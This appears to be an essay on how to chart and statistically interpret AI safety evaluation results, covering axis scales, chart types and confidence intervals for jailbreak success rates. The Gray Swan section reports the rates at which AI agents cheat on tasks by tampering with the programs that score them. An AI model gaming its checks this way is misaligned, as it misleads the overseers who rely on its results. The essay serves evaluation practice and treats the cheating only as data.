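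Guessing between two periods would produce about 50% correct answers, so a result of 10% suggests that people were making the same mistake. They apparently took a flatter stretch of the line for a smaller increase, as it would be on a linear graph. A log scale is also the wrong tool for the question, which was about the absolute number of deaths. People might have done better with the log graph if Romano and colleagues had asked when deaths grew by the larger percentage. Readers of a log chart of attack success rates can make the same error, because a rise from 1% to 3% is taller on it than a rise from 20% to 40%, although the second adds ten times as many percentage points.

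In *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19* (2020), Romano and colleagues report that participants also predicted the number of deaths one week ahead, when the total was 39,014. The average prediction was 71,250 with the log graph and 63,429 with the linear graph, and the actual number was 54,256. The two groups were about equally confident. The linear graph led to better predictions, but about 53% of them still fell outside the 99% range of the researchers' own forecast, compared with 64% for the log graph.

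Romano and colleagues also conclude that the scale changed how worried people were and which policies they supported, but the evidence for this is weaker. In unadjusted comparisons between the two randomly chosen groups, none of the differences in attitudes was significant at the 5% level. They became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, and some of these, such as whether people had understood the graph, could depend on the scale. Adjusting for a variable that the scale affects can create a difference in attitudes that the scale did not cause.

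*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* reports a survey of 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020, which compared a linear graph, a log graph and no graph, and found no effect on support for confinement. It is fairly well established that people misread absolute changes on log graphs, but much less clear that this affects their opinions. People who had followed the pandemic for weeks may not have needed a graph to form a view. Most readers of a chart of AI safety results know far less about the subject, so the chart could matter more to them.

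### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan also tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, calculated the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, and averaged the shares. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

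The choice of scale determines which gaps stand out. On a chart 10 cm tall, two of them would look like this:

| Gap | Percentage points | Ratio | Linear, 0% to 100% | Log, 0.1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 0.3 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Grok 4.7 to Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 cm | 0.3 cm |

If a company runs a million similar tasks, switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Grok 4.7 would prevent about 119,000 cases of cheating, and switching from Fable 5.2 to Astra would prevent about 33,000. The linear axis ranks these gaps correctly by the number of cases prevented. But a company that worries about cheating would probably not consider either of the two worst models, and the linear axis leaves very little room to show differences among the best ones.

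A headline writer can choose among several ratios to describe the same results. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 78 times as often as Astra, Astra completed runs without cheating 2.7 times as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the odds of cheating were 209 times as high for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Astra's cheating rate had been 1.6% instead of 0.8%, the ratio of cheating rates would have dropped from 78 to 39, though few users would notice the difference in practice.

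Error bars also look different on the two scales. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around the measured 4.1%. On the linear axis, the error bar would extend 3 mm below the point and 4 mm above it. On the log axis, it would extend 18 mm below and 9 mm above, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the true rate is more likely to be far below 4.1% than far above it. The range covers almost the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%), which is easier to see on the log axis because the full linear axis places all these models close together.

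A breakdown by scenario would be hard to draw on a log axis, because a log axis can't show zero. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean, for example, that a model cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

For a general audience, two linear panels would probably work better here than a log axis. A panel from 0% to 70% would separate the models that rarely cheat from those that cheat about half the time or more. A second panel from 0% to 10% would spread out the best models, with Astra at 0.8 cm, Fable 5.2 at 4.1 cm and Gemini 4 Neon at 8 cm. Both panels start at zero, and neither requires readers to think in ratios. A log axis is more useful when the rates span three or four powers of ten, because a few linear panels can't show them all.

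### METR's time horizons

The case for a log axis is strongest for quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Such growth appears as a steepening curve on a linear axis but as a straight line on a log axis, which people find easier to extend. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that log scaling helped participants anticipate the course of an epidemic at growth rates of around 31%. Their predictions on the log graphs also didn't depend on the axis range.

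This seems to contradict Romano and colleagues' finding that people made poor predictions from a log graph. One likely reason is that US deaths were no longer growing at a constant rate. Over the week that participants had to predict, the total rose by less than 5% a day on average, much more slowly than earlier in the outbreak. The line on the log graph was flattening, so anyone who extended its earlier slope would predict too many deaths.

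METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses both linear and log axes for its chart of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Unlike an attack success rate, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it can't be plotted on a logit axis.

Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every six months, rising from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years. On a linear axis from 0 to 16 hours, the first year's progress fills 19% of the height and the second year's fills 75%, so progress seems to take off in the second year. If the doubling continues for another two years, the axis has to reach 256 hours. The rise from 1 to 16 hours then fills only 6% of the height, and progress seems to take off in the fourth year instead, even though the growth rate never changed. On a log axis, each year of this growth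 takes up the same height, and a real acceleration would make the line steeper.

A log axis gives an increase from 1 to 2 minutes the same height as an increase from 8 to 16 hours. The second increase matters far more to anyone who wants to hand over a day's work, and a linear axis makes this obvious. A log axis can also make a poor estimate look precise. If a model's estimated horizon is 4 hours, with an interval from 2 to 8 hours, the interval fills 60% of a linear axis from 0 to 10 hours but only 16% of a log axis from 1 minute to 100 hours. A log axis is the right choice for judging whether progress is speeding up, but a linear axis, or simply the number of hours, is better for judging how much work a model can take over.

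### The token axis in the Opus 4.8 system card

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 plots the share of problems solved on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real-world programming, against the average number of *tokens* used per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces one by one, and the chart shows them on a horizontal log scale. Users can set how much effort the model makes, and more effort generally means more tokens. The chart measures capability, not safety, but the same choice of scale arises whenever a chart plots a success rate against effort, such as the number of attempts an attacker makes.

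The obvious objection to a log axis for tokens is that it makes extra effort look cheap, because users pay per token. Suppose that each doubling of tokens raises the share of solved problems by two percentage points. At Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens adds 25 cents per task, while going from 40,000 to 80,000 adds a dollar for the same gain. A log axis gives both steps the same width, so the results form a straight line and the returns look steady. On a linear axis the line would flatten, and readers would see that each further point costs more.

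Still, a log axis is useful if the effort settings range from a few thousand tokens to a hundred thousand, because a linear axis would crowd the low-effort settings together at the left edge. On a log axis, the horizontal distance between two models' lines also shows the ratio of tokens they need to reach the same result. The choice of axis doesn't affect the caption's claim that Opus 4.8 at minimum effort matches the best result of the older Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, because that claim compares heights. If anything, the log axis makes the new model's advantage look smaller here. If Opus 4.8 needed 10,000 tokens for a result that took Opus 4.7 80,000, the gap would fill 88% of a linear axis from 0 to 80,000 tokens but 45% of a log axis from 1,000 to 100,000.

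The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), sensibly concluded from the chart that extra effort can make up for about one generation of models, "but that's about it". The blogger also suspects that users should often avoid the maximum setting. Anthropic notes in the caption that Opus 4.8 peaks one setting below the maximum, and that the token axis is logarithmic.

The log axis is therefore defensible, and the objection is mainly a reason to add information, such as the average cost per task printed beside each point. Buyers could then see what the last few percentage points cost, and the cheap settings would not be crowded together.

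## How does the type of chart affect the comparison?

People read some types of chart more accurately than others, even though all of them can represent the data correctly. For example, a chart could show model A's rate of 3% and model B's rate of 5% as two dots at different heights, two bars of different lengths, two pie slices with angles of 10.8 and 18 degrees, two circles with different areas, or two shades of blue.

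### How accurately do people read each encoding?

In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) ranked the ways of encoding a number by how accurately they expected people to read them:

1. Position on a common scale
2. Position on separate scales that don't line up
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and color saturation

The researchers tested position on a common scale against length and angle, and based the lower ranks on older research and their own judgment. In two experiments, each with 51 people in the analysis, participants estimated what percentage a smaller value was of a larger one. The average error was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for lengths as for positions, and about twice as large for angles. The paper describes the length result as "40%-250% larger", but an error 2.5 times as large is only 150% larger.

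When bars stand on the same baseline, readers can compare the positions of their tops. In stacked bars, most segments start at different heights, so readers have to compare lengths instead. If a chart splits a model's responses into full compliance, partial compliance and refusal, only the bottom segments share a baseline, so the successful attacks belong there.

In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated the test online with 50 people per chart. People again judged position more accurately than length, but they judged angle no less accurately than length, and they were least accurate with area.

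Later experiments have weakened the case for a fixed ranking. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed 49 people two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and asked them to redraw them from memory. The ranking did not hold, even for two values. The number of values affected performance roughly ten times as much as the encoding did, which is a good reason to leave irrelevant models off a chart. People also consistently drew small values too large. The smallest value in the test was a tenth of the full range, so it is unclear how well this finding applies to a rate of 3% on an axis that ends at 100%.

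People also differ in how accurately they read each type of chart. *The Risks of Ranking* (Davis, Pu and colleagues, 2022) collected 130,800 judgments from 109 people. Bar charts were best on average, but 20% to 25% of people consistently did better with a pie, bubble or stacked bar chart. Expected error differed by 1 to 1.5 percentage points between those three chart types, and by 1.5 to 3 points between people.

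In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop running such experiments and instead evaluate charts with computer models of human vision. They argue that small changes in the data or design can change what people see, even when the encoding stays the same. Their main examples are patterns in scatterplots and colored maps, so the argument seems weaker for a chart that compares two rates.

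For models A and B, a reader who is off by 3 points would judge A's rate to be 57% or 63% of B's instead of 60%. That error hardly matters when a few prompts could change the result by more. The ranking is still a sensible default, but it is more important that the chart shows the comparison readers want to make.

### Bars, dots, heatmaps and tables

| Chart | What readers can judge about 3% and 5% | What gets lost |
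|---|---|---|
| Bars | Which rate is higher and, on a short axis, by how much | The gap, if the axis runs to 100% |
| Dots with intervals | The gap and the uncertainty of each rate | The uncertainty of the gap itself |
| Lines | How each rate changes with time or number of attempts | The exact gap between two sloping lines |
| Heatmap | Whether both rates are low compared with many others | The gap, unless the color range is narrow |
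| Radar chart | Whether one model does worse on most types of attack | The size of the gap on each type |
| Table | Both rates and the exact gap | Patterns across many models |

People read bars and dots about equally well. The Psychonomic Society's *You can obscure a lot by just plotting* describes an experiment in which participants picked the larger of two values. They did about as well with dots as with ordinary bars, but worse when the bars did not line up. Dots do not need a zero baseline, leave room for an interval on both sides, and avoid some misreadings of error bars on bar charts.

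*Du Bois Wrapped Bar Chart* (2020) cites evidence that shorter bars are harder to compare, which is another reason not to plot low rates such as those of A and B on a full axis. The distance between bars also matters, according to *An experiment in graphical perception*, so two models that readers are likely to compare should be next to each other.

Heatmaps, which give each result a colored cell, are useful when there are too many results for a bar chart. Gray Swan's cheating tests, with 20 models and 25 scenarios, would fill 500 cells, and a scenario in which most models cheat would stand out as a dark row. McColeman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which color worked at least as well as position for comparing averages. But a gap of two points is almost invisible in a heatmap. If 256 shades cover the range from 0% to 100%, A and B are about five shades apart.

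The choice of colors can help a little. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that people notice small differences in lightness most easily near white, so a heatmap of mostly low rates should probably use the lightest shades for those rates. Reda and colleagues explain that rainbow scales divide an image into bands that look like categories. If green changes to yellow at 4%, A and B look like different kinds of model, but so would two models at 3.9% and 4.1%.

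A table avoids these problems when readers need exact numbers, as Cleveland and McGill acknowledge. A sentence is enough to compare two models, but charts become more useful as the number of models grows.

### Lines and double axes

A line between A and B suggests a trend, although they are two separate models, and its slope depends on the layout. On a chart 10 cm tall with an axis from 0% to 6%, the line rises at 59 degrees if the models' names are 2 cm apart and at 23 degrees if they are 8 cm apart. The order of the models also changes the line's shape. If a third model, C, has a rate of 4%, the line rises steadily in the order A, C, B but peaks at B in the order A, B, C.

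Lines make sense when the horizontal axis shows a quantity, such as time or the number of attempts. Cleveland and McGill argue that people understand the relationship between two quantities by perceiving slopes, which a line makes easy to see. However, readers have to judge the vertical gap between two lines as a length. This is hard when the lines are steep, because the shortest distance between them is smaller than the vertical gap. For parallel lines that rise at 45 degrees, the shortest distance is 71% of the vertical gap.

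Two vertical axes create a further problem, because the chart maker can decide whether and where the lines cross. Suppose a developer improves a model's safeguards over a year. The attack success rate falls steadily from 5% to 3%, while the share of harmless requests that the model refuses rises from 10% to 14%. The left axis shows the attack success rate and runs from 0% to 6%.

| Right axis, for refusals | Where the lines cross |
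|---|---|
| 0% to 15% | 28% of the way through the year |
| 0% to 20% | 63% of the way through the year |
| 0% to 50% | Nowhere |

A reader could easily mistake the crossing for the moment when the safeguards began to do more harm than good. The lines would never meet on a shared axis, because the refusal rate is higher all year. Two stacked panels would show both trends without an accidental crossing.

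*Misinformed by Visualization* (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists double axes among the misleading devices that researchers most often study. It adds that researchers usually choose which devices to study from experience, so their choices are little evidence of how common a problem is. The paper's own collection of 1,143 flawed charts contained 74 types of problem.

### Radar charts

*On Defining Chart Types Boundaries* (2026) defines a radar chart as one with three or more equally spaced axes that start at the same point, with lines joining the values. Each axis, or spoke, represents a separate attribute, and the angles between spokes have no meaning. To compare two models, a chart maker could use one spoke for each type of attack and draw one polygon for each model.

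Reordering the spokes of a radar chart changes the polygon's shape and area but not the data. *Off the radar*, an article in the magazine *Significance*, shows a chart that looks like an eight-sided hat in one order and a triangle in another. Suppose three types of attack succeed against a model 6% of the time and three others 1% of the time. If the high and low rates alternate around the chart, the polygon is a thin three-pointed star. If the three high rates are next to each other, the area is 2.4 times as large.

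The order of the axes also affects how well people can compare shapes. *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes* (2019) tested small radial charts called star glyphs and found that people grouped similar ones better when the axis order produced clear spikes. In *Shape-driven Coordinate Ordering for Star Glyph Sets via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), 30 computer science students compared glyphs with the axes in their original order and in an order chosen by an algorithm. For 73% of the questions, they thought the algorithm's order separated the groups better. A good order can therefore make profiles easier to recognize, but choosing the order also gives the chart maker a lot of control over which differences stand out.

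Area exaggerates differences even when the order of the axes doesn't matter. If attacks of every type succeed 3% of the time against A and 5% against B, the two polygons have the same shape, but B's has 2.8 times the area. The area is 178% larger and the rate is 67% higher, so the lie factor is 2.7. The effect on readers may be smaller, because people tend to underestimate differences in area. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve to people's estimates for squares, and on that curve an area 2.8 times as large would look only about 1.5 times as large. The two errors could partly cancel out, but it would be unwise to count on this with irregular polygons.

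Giving each spoke its own range makes the chart even harder to interpret. A gap of two points takes up a third of a spoke that runs from 0% to 6%, but only a fiftieth of one that runs from 0% to 100%. If each spoke runs from the lowest rate to the highest, a chart with only A and B puts A at the center and B at the rim, whether the gap is 2 points or 0.02. A shared range from zero avoids this, but a radar chart 10 cm wide has spokes only 5 cm long. If they run to 100%, the two-point gap between A and B is 1 mm.

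The experiments mostly favor ordinary charts, though less decisively than the geometry might suggest. In *Towards Adaptive Information Visualization*, Toker, Conati and colleagues (2012) asked 35 people to compare students' grades in eight courses, a task similar to comparing models on eight types of attack. On simple questions, participants took 14.25 seconds with bar charts and 19 seconds with radar charts. The times didn't differ significantly on harder questions, perhaps because participants had practiced by then. The study can't show much about accuracy, because participants had unlimited time and nearly always answered correctly.

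Other circular charts have also done worse than straight ones in tests. *Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (2022) reports that accuracy was 7.5% to 13.7% lower with circular layouts than with straight ones in three groups of participants. In *A Comparison of Radial and Linear Charts for Visualizing Daily Patterns*, Waldner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) showed traffic accidents by the hour, which should suit circular charts because people are used to reading hours from a clock. Their 92 participants were still fastest and most accurate with a plain 24-hour bar chart, and they preferred it.

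A dot plot with one row for each type of attack can replace most radar charts. All rows share the same axis, so a two-point gap is equally wide in each, and reordering the rows doesn't create a new shape.

### Plotting the difference

Someone who has to choose between A and B probably wants to know how much more often attacks succeed against B. With two bars, readers have to subtract to find out. A difference plot shows the answer as a dot at +2 percentage points, beside a line at zero for no difference.

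Lee and colleagues provide some support for this design. They asked 105 people either to judge how far one mark was from a fixed end of a line or to estimate the difference between the positions of marks on two lines. People were more accurate with the single mark, even when the two lines started at the same level. The lines had no scales or labels, so the advantage may be smaller on a real chart, where readers can look up both values.

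A difference plot can also show the uncertainty of the difference. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, and readers could see that it includes zero. Separate intervals for A and B don't show this directly. They also can't reflect that both models received the same prompts, which can narrow the interval for the difference.

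The main objection is that the plot doesn't show the absolute level. A dot at +2 percentage points could represent a rise from 3% to 5%, from 60% to 62%, or from 0.1% to 2.1%. The first two would lead to very different release decisions, and the third is a 21-fold increase.

Showing both the two rates and the difference between them is better than showing either alone. A left panel from 0% to 8% could show the rates with their intervals, and a right panel from −2 to +6 percentage points could show the difference. If the panels are equally wide, one percentage point has the same length in each, so the right panel doesn't make the gap look larger.

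This design gets crowded with many models, since ten models have 45 pairwise differences. The chart maker can instead compare every model with one reference, such as the developer's previous model. It is best to choose the reference before seeing the results, because a weak enough reference makes almost any new model look good.

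## How uncertain is a measured rate?

If the prompts are independent, the standard error of a measured attack success rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of prompts. For model A, that is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or 0.85 percentage points. For model B, it is 1.09 points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

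The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate. It runs from 1.3% to 4.7% for A and from 2.9% to 7.1% for B. The multiplier is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. The average of many independent results approximately follows this distribution, according to the central limit theorem.

### Why the simple interval fails near zero

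The approximation is poor when only a few attacks succeed. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the testers use 100 prompts. In about 37% of such tests, no attack succeeds, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which misses the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 63% of tests instead of 95%. It can also extend below zero, as it does with one to three successes on 400 prompts.

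*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the simple interval on 80,000 simulated sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The formula is least reliable when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, but the simulated rates were spread evenly across the whole range, so most were far from either end. The 92.5% figure is therefore too optimistic for low attack success rates.

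The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, but it calculates the standard error from the possible true rate instead of the measured one. If A's true rate were 5.2%, for example, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and the measured 3% would be 1.96 standard errors too low. So 5.2% is the upper end of A's interval. The formula for both ends, with *z* = 1.96, is

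(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 1.7% to 5.2% for A and 3.3% to 7.6% for B. Both intervals extend further above the measured rate than below it. The correction is small with 12 or 20 successes but matters a lot with two or three.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), for example, include Wilson intervals in the main chart of *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each model and counted how many were "universal", meaning that they worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area, such as chemical weapons. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, a rate of 6.3% with a Wilson interval of 5.0% to 8.0%, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rate of 1.8% with an interval of 1.1% to 2.8%.

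### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses the exact probabilities of each number of successes instead of an approximation. For independent prompts, it contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever the true rate is. For A, it runs from 1.6% to 5.2%. It is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval. The exact interval is a better choice when falling short of 95% would be a serious problem, for instance when a developer has promised to release a model only if its rate is below a fixed limit.

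A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each possible true rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the updated distribution for A is a beta distribution with parameters 13 and 389, which are the numbers of successes and failures plus one each. Its middle 95% runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, almost the same as the Wilson interval, but it is easier to interpret. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that A's true rate is in this range. The same method gives a probability of about 92% that B's true rate is higher than A's, if the two sets of results are independent.

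Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods mainly for small tests with a more complicated structure, such as paired results or groups of related questions, where good alternatives are harder to find. Critics usually object that the choice of prior is arbitrary. With 400 prompts, that choice hardly matters for A, but it can matter for a model that fails once or not at all.

### What do zero successes show?

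A model that resists all 400 attacks could still have a true attack success rate above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of no successes in *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*, and for 400 attacks it gives a bound of about 0.75%.

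*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that complies with none of them could have a true compliance rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper end (0.95% for 0 of 400 with Wilson's formula), so a chart should specify which kind it shows.

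Timm and colleagues use a bound in a second chart, which shows the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they plot the lowest cost statistically compatible with this result and mark it with a ">" sign. Up to 0.3% of such random jailbreaks could still be universal against these models, according to the rule of three. The sign means that the true cost may be much higher, or that there may be no universal jailbreak to find.

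A test with no failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts if its true failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which makes a clean result fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. To reduce that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 prompts.

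Kaur also argues, correctly, that a clean result outweighs a single observed failure when the failure rate in question is high enough. But both results can favor the same rate. If we are comparing rates of 0.5% and 1%, one failure in 520 prompts favors the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times. A clean result favors the lower rate more strongly.

### Comparing two models

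If A and B had faced separate sets of 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be

SE(B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

or 1.38 points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side of the 2-point difference gives the interval mentioned earlier, from about −0.7 to 4.7 points. A more accurate method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives −0.8 to 4.9. Either way, the interval includes zero, so the data don't rule out equal true rates. They also don't rule out that B's rate is more than four points higher, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models are equally safe.

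But A and B faced the same prompts, and this calculation ignores that. Some prompts are harder to resist than others, and a hard prompt tends to raise both rates at once. A *paired comparison* removes this shared variation by looking at the difference on each prompt. Suppose the results look like this:

| | B fails | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 10 prompts | 2 prompts |
| A resists | 10 prompts | 378 prompts |

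The difference is +1 on the ten prompts where only B failed, −1 on the two where only A failed, and 0 on the rest. The average difference is 8/400, or 2 points, as before. The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 12/400 − 0.02² = 0.0296. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.86 points. The 95% interval now runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so it excludes zero.

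The models' results differ on only 12 prompts, so the normal approximation may be inaccurate. A *sign test* checks the result without it. If A and B were equally likely to be the one that failed on each of those prompts, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur 3.9% of the time. This also suggests that the difference is probably real, but the evidence is not strong.

Two separate error bars can't show any of this. The bars for A and B depend only on the totals of 12 and 20, which fit many patterns of overlap:

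| Prompts on which both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 | −0.8 to 4.8 points |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 0.6 to 3.4 points |

The separate error bars are identical in all three rows. To calculate the interval for the difference, readers need the results for each prompt, or at least the correlation between the two models' results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore asks developers to publish pairwise differences, their standard errors and these correlations. If *r* is the correlation, the paired standard error is

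SE(B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

In the example with ten shared failures, *r* is 0.63, and the formula gives 0.86 points again.

Miller, who wrote the paper at Anthropic, uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show why standard errors matter when comparing models. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon scores higher on the third, by 2.5 points, so counting wins favors Dreadnought. But the paired standard errors for Dreadnought's leads are 2.1 and 1.7 points, because one of these tests has only 164 questions and the other repeats the same 250 questions in several languages. Galleon's lead, on a test with 5,000 questions, has a paired standard error of 0.7 points and is the only one of the three that is statistically significant.

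Pairing also reduces uncertainty in real results. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, question by question. On many tests, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. With separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large. These results come from tests of abilities such as programming and mathematics, and the pattern may not hold for attacks.

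### How many prompts are enough?

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two separate samples and a two-sided 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the assumed true rates, *d* is the difference between them, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. Detecting a difference between 3% and 5% takes about 1,500 prompts per model. With 400, the power is only about 30%.

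A test with low power also tends to exaggerate the differences it detects. With 400 separate prompts per model, a difference has to be at least about 2.7 points to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction will be too large.

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. If the models share failures as often as in the example with ten shared failures, about 580 prompts are enough for 80% power. Miller's more general formula also allows for several responses per prompt. In a worked example, detecting a 3-point difference in test scores takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. That is a reasonable starting point for ordinary test scores, but too few for very rare failures. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts per model by the formula for separate samples.

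Existing safety tests are much smaller. Kaur calculated the power of eight of them to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided significance level of 5%:

| Test | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight benchmarks reached 80% power, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model, or 4,700 with a two-sided test. At a starting rate of 8%, half of them had enough power. The calculation uses only the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so it doesn't measure benchmark quality. Two benchmarks in the table don't measure harmful compliance. Kaur points out that the 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and that SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

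Using more prompts also doesn't solve the problem of making many comparisons. If all ten models on a chart were equally safe, on average about two of the 45 pairs would still differ significantly by chance. A developer who picks out the most impressive pair after seeing the results can't rely on the usual 95% interval for that difference.

### Related prompts

The formulas so far assume that each prompt adds new information. In practice, testers often write several versions of one request or put many requests into the same template. A model that resists one version will probably resist the others, so ten versions can't tell testers as much as ten unrelated prompts. If each group contains *m* prompts and the correlation between results within a group is *r*, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

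design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

If the 400 prompts came from 40 templates with ten prompts each, and *r* was 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The test would be about as informative as one with 210 independent prompts, and the standard errors would be 38% larger. If the same factor applied to the paired differences, their interval of 0.3 to 3.7 points would widen to about −0.3 to 4.3. That interval includes zero, so this modest correlation would make the difference between A and B inconclusive again.

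Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which use the results to estimate how similar the members of each group are. On three real tests, these errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large as ordinary standard errors. The largest increase was on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

A score can be much less certain when many of the test problems come from the same template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a larger collection and measured how much one model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. In the ten-template sets, ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as in the other sets and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

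The correlation within templates was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, this gives a design effect of 7.7, which predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. The observed standard deviation was about 3.5 times as large. According to Qiu, the formula underestimated the increase because the supply of templates was limited. Drawing 100 different templates used up much of that supply, so those scores varied less than the formula assumes.

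In the same study, programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. The correlation depends heavily on the test, so testers have to estimate it from data. For jailbreak templates, a high correlation seems plausible, because a template that gets past a model's safeguards with one request will often do so with others.

Clustered methods also need enough groups. Qiu found that with ten templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. When all 40 programming tasks came from a single project, the equivalent method's intervals never contained the true score, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ. Ordinary intervals widened using a correlation from earlier results contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on the concentrated sets. A developer with old test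 results could do the same for a new model.

Repeated responses to one prompt are also a group. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. For four prompts, the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of the prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

This is a rate per prompt, which isn't enough to calculate the rate per response. That rate could range from 0.24% (4 of 1,640), if one response failed for each of the four prompts, to 1.2% (20 of 1,640), if all five did. Anthropic mentioned that one prompt produced a bad response about half the time, which suggests that the failures were concentrated. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would therefore make the interval too narrow, even if the number of harmful responses were known.

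The same caution applies to the computer-use test described earlier, which made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Even if the correlation between attempts within a scenario were only 0.05, the 2,800 attempts would be equivalent to about 256 independent ones. All five successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 occurred in one scenario, which suggests that the attempts were not independent.

### Which kinds of variation does an interval include?

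Readers can interpret an interval only if they know what would change if the test were repeated. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a test's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The choice of prompts adds no uncertainty if a company only wants to know how a model responds to its own 400 prompts, but it does add uncertainty for most readers of a safety chart, who also want to know how the model responds to other prompts.

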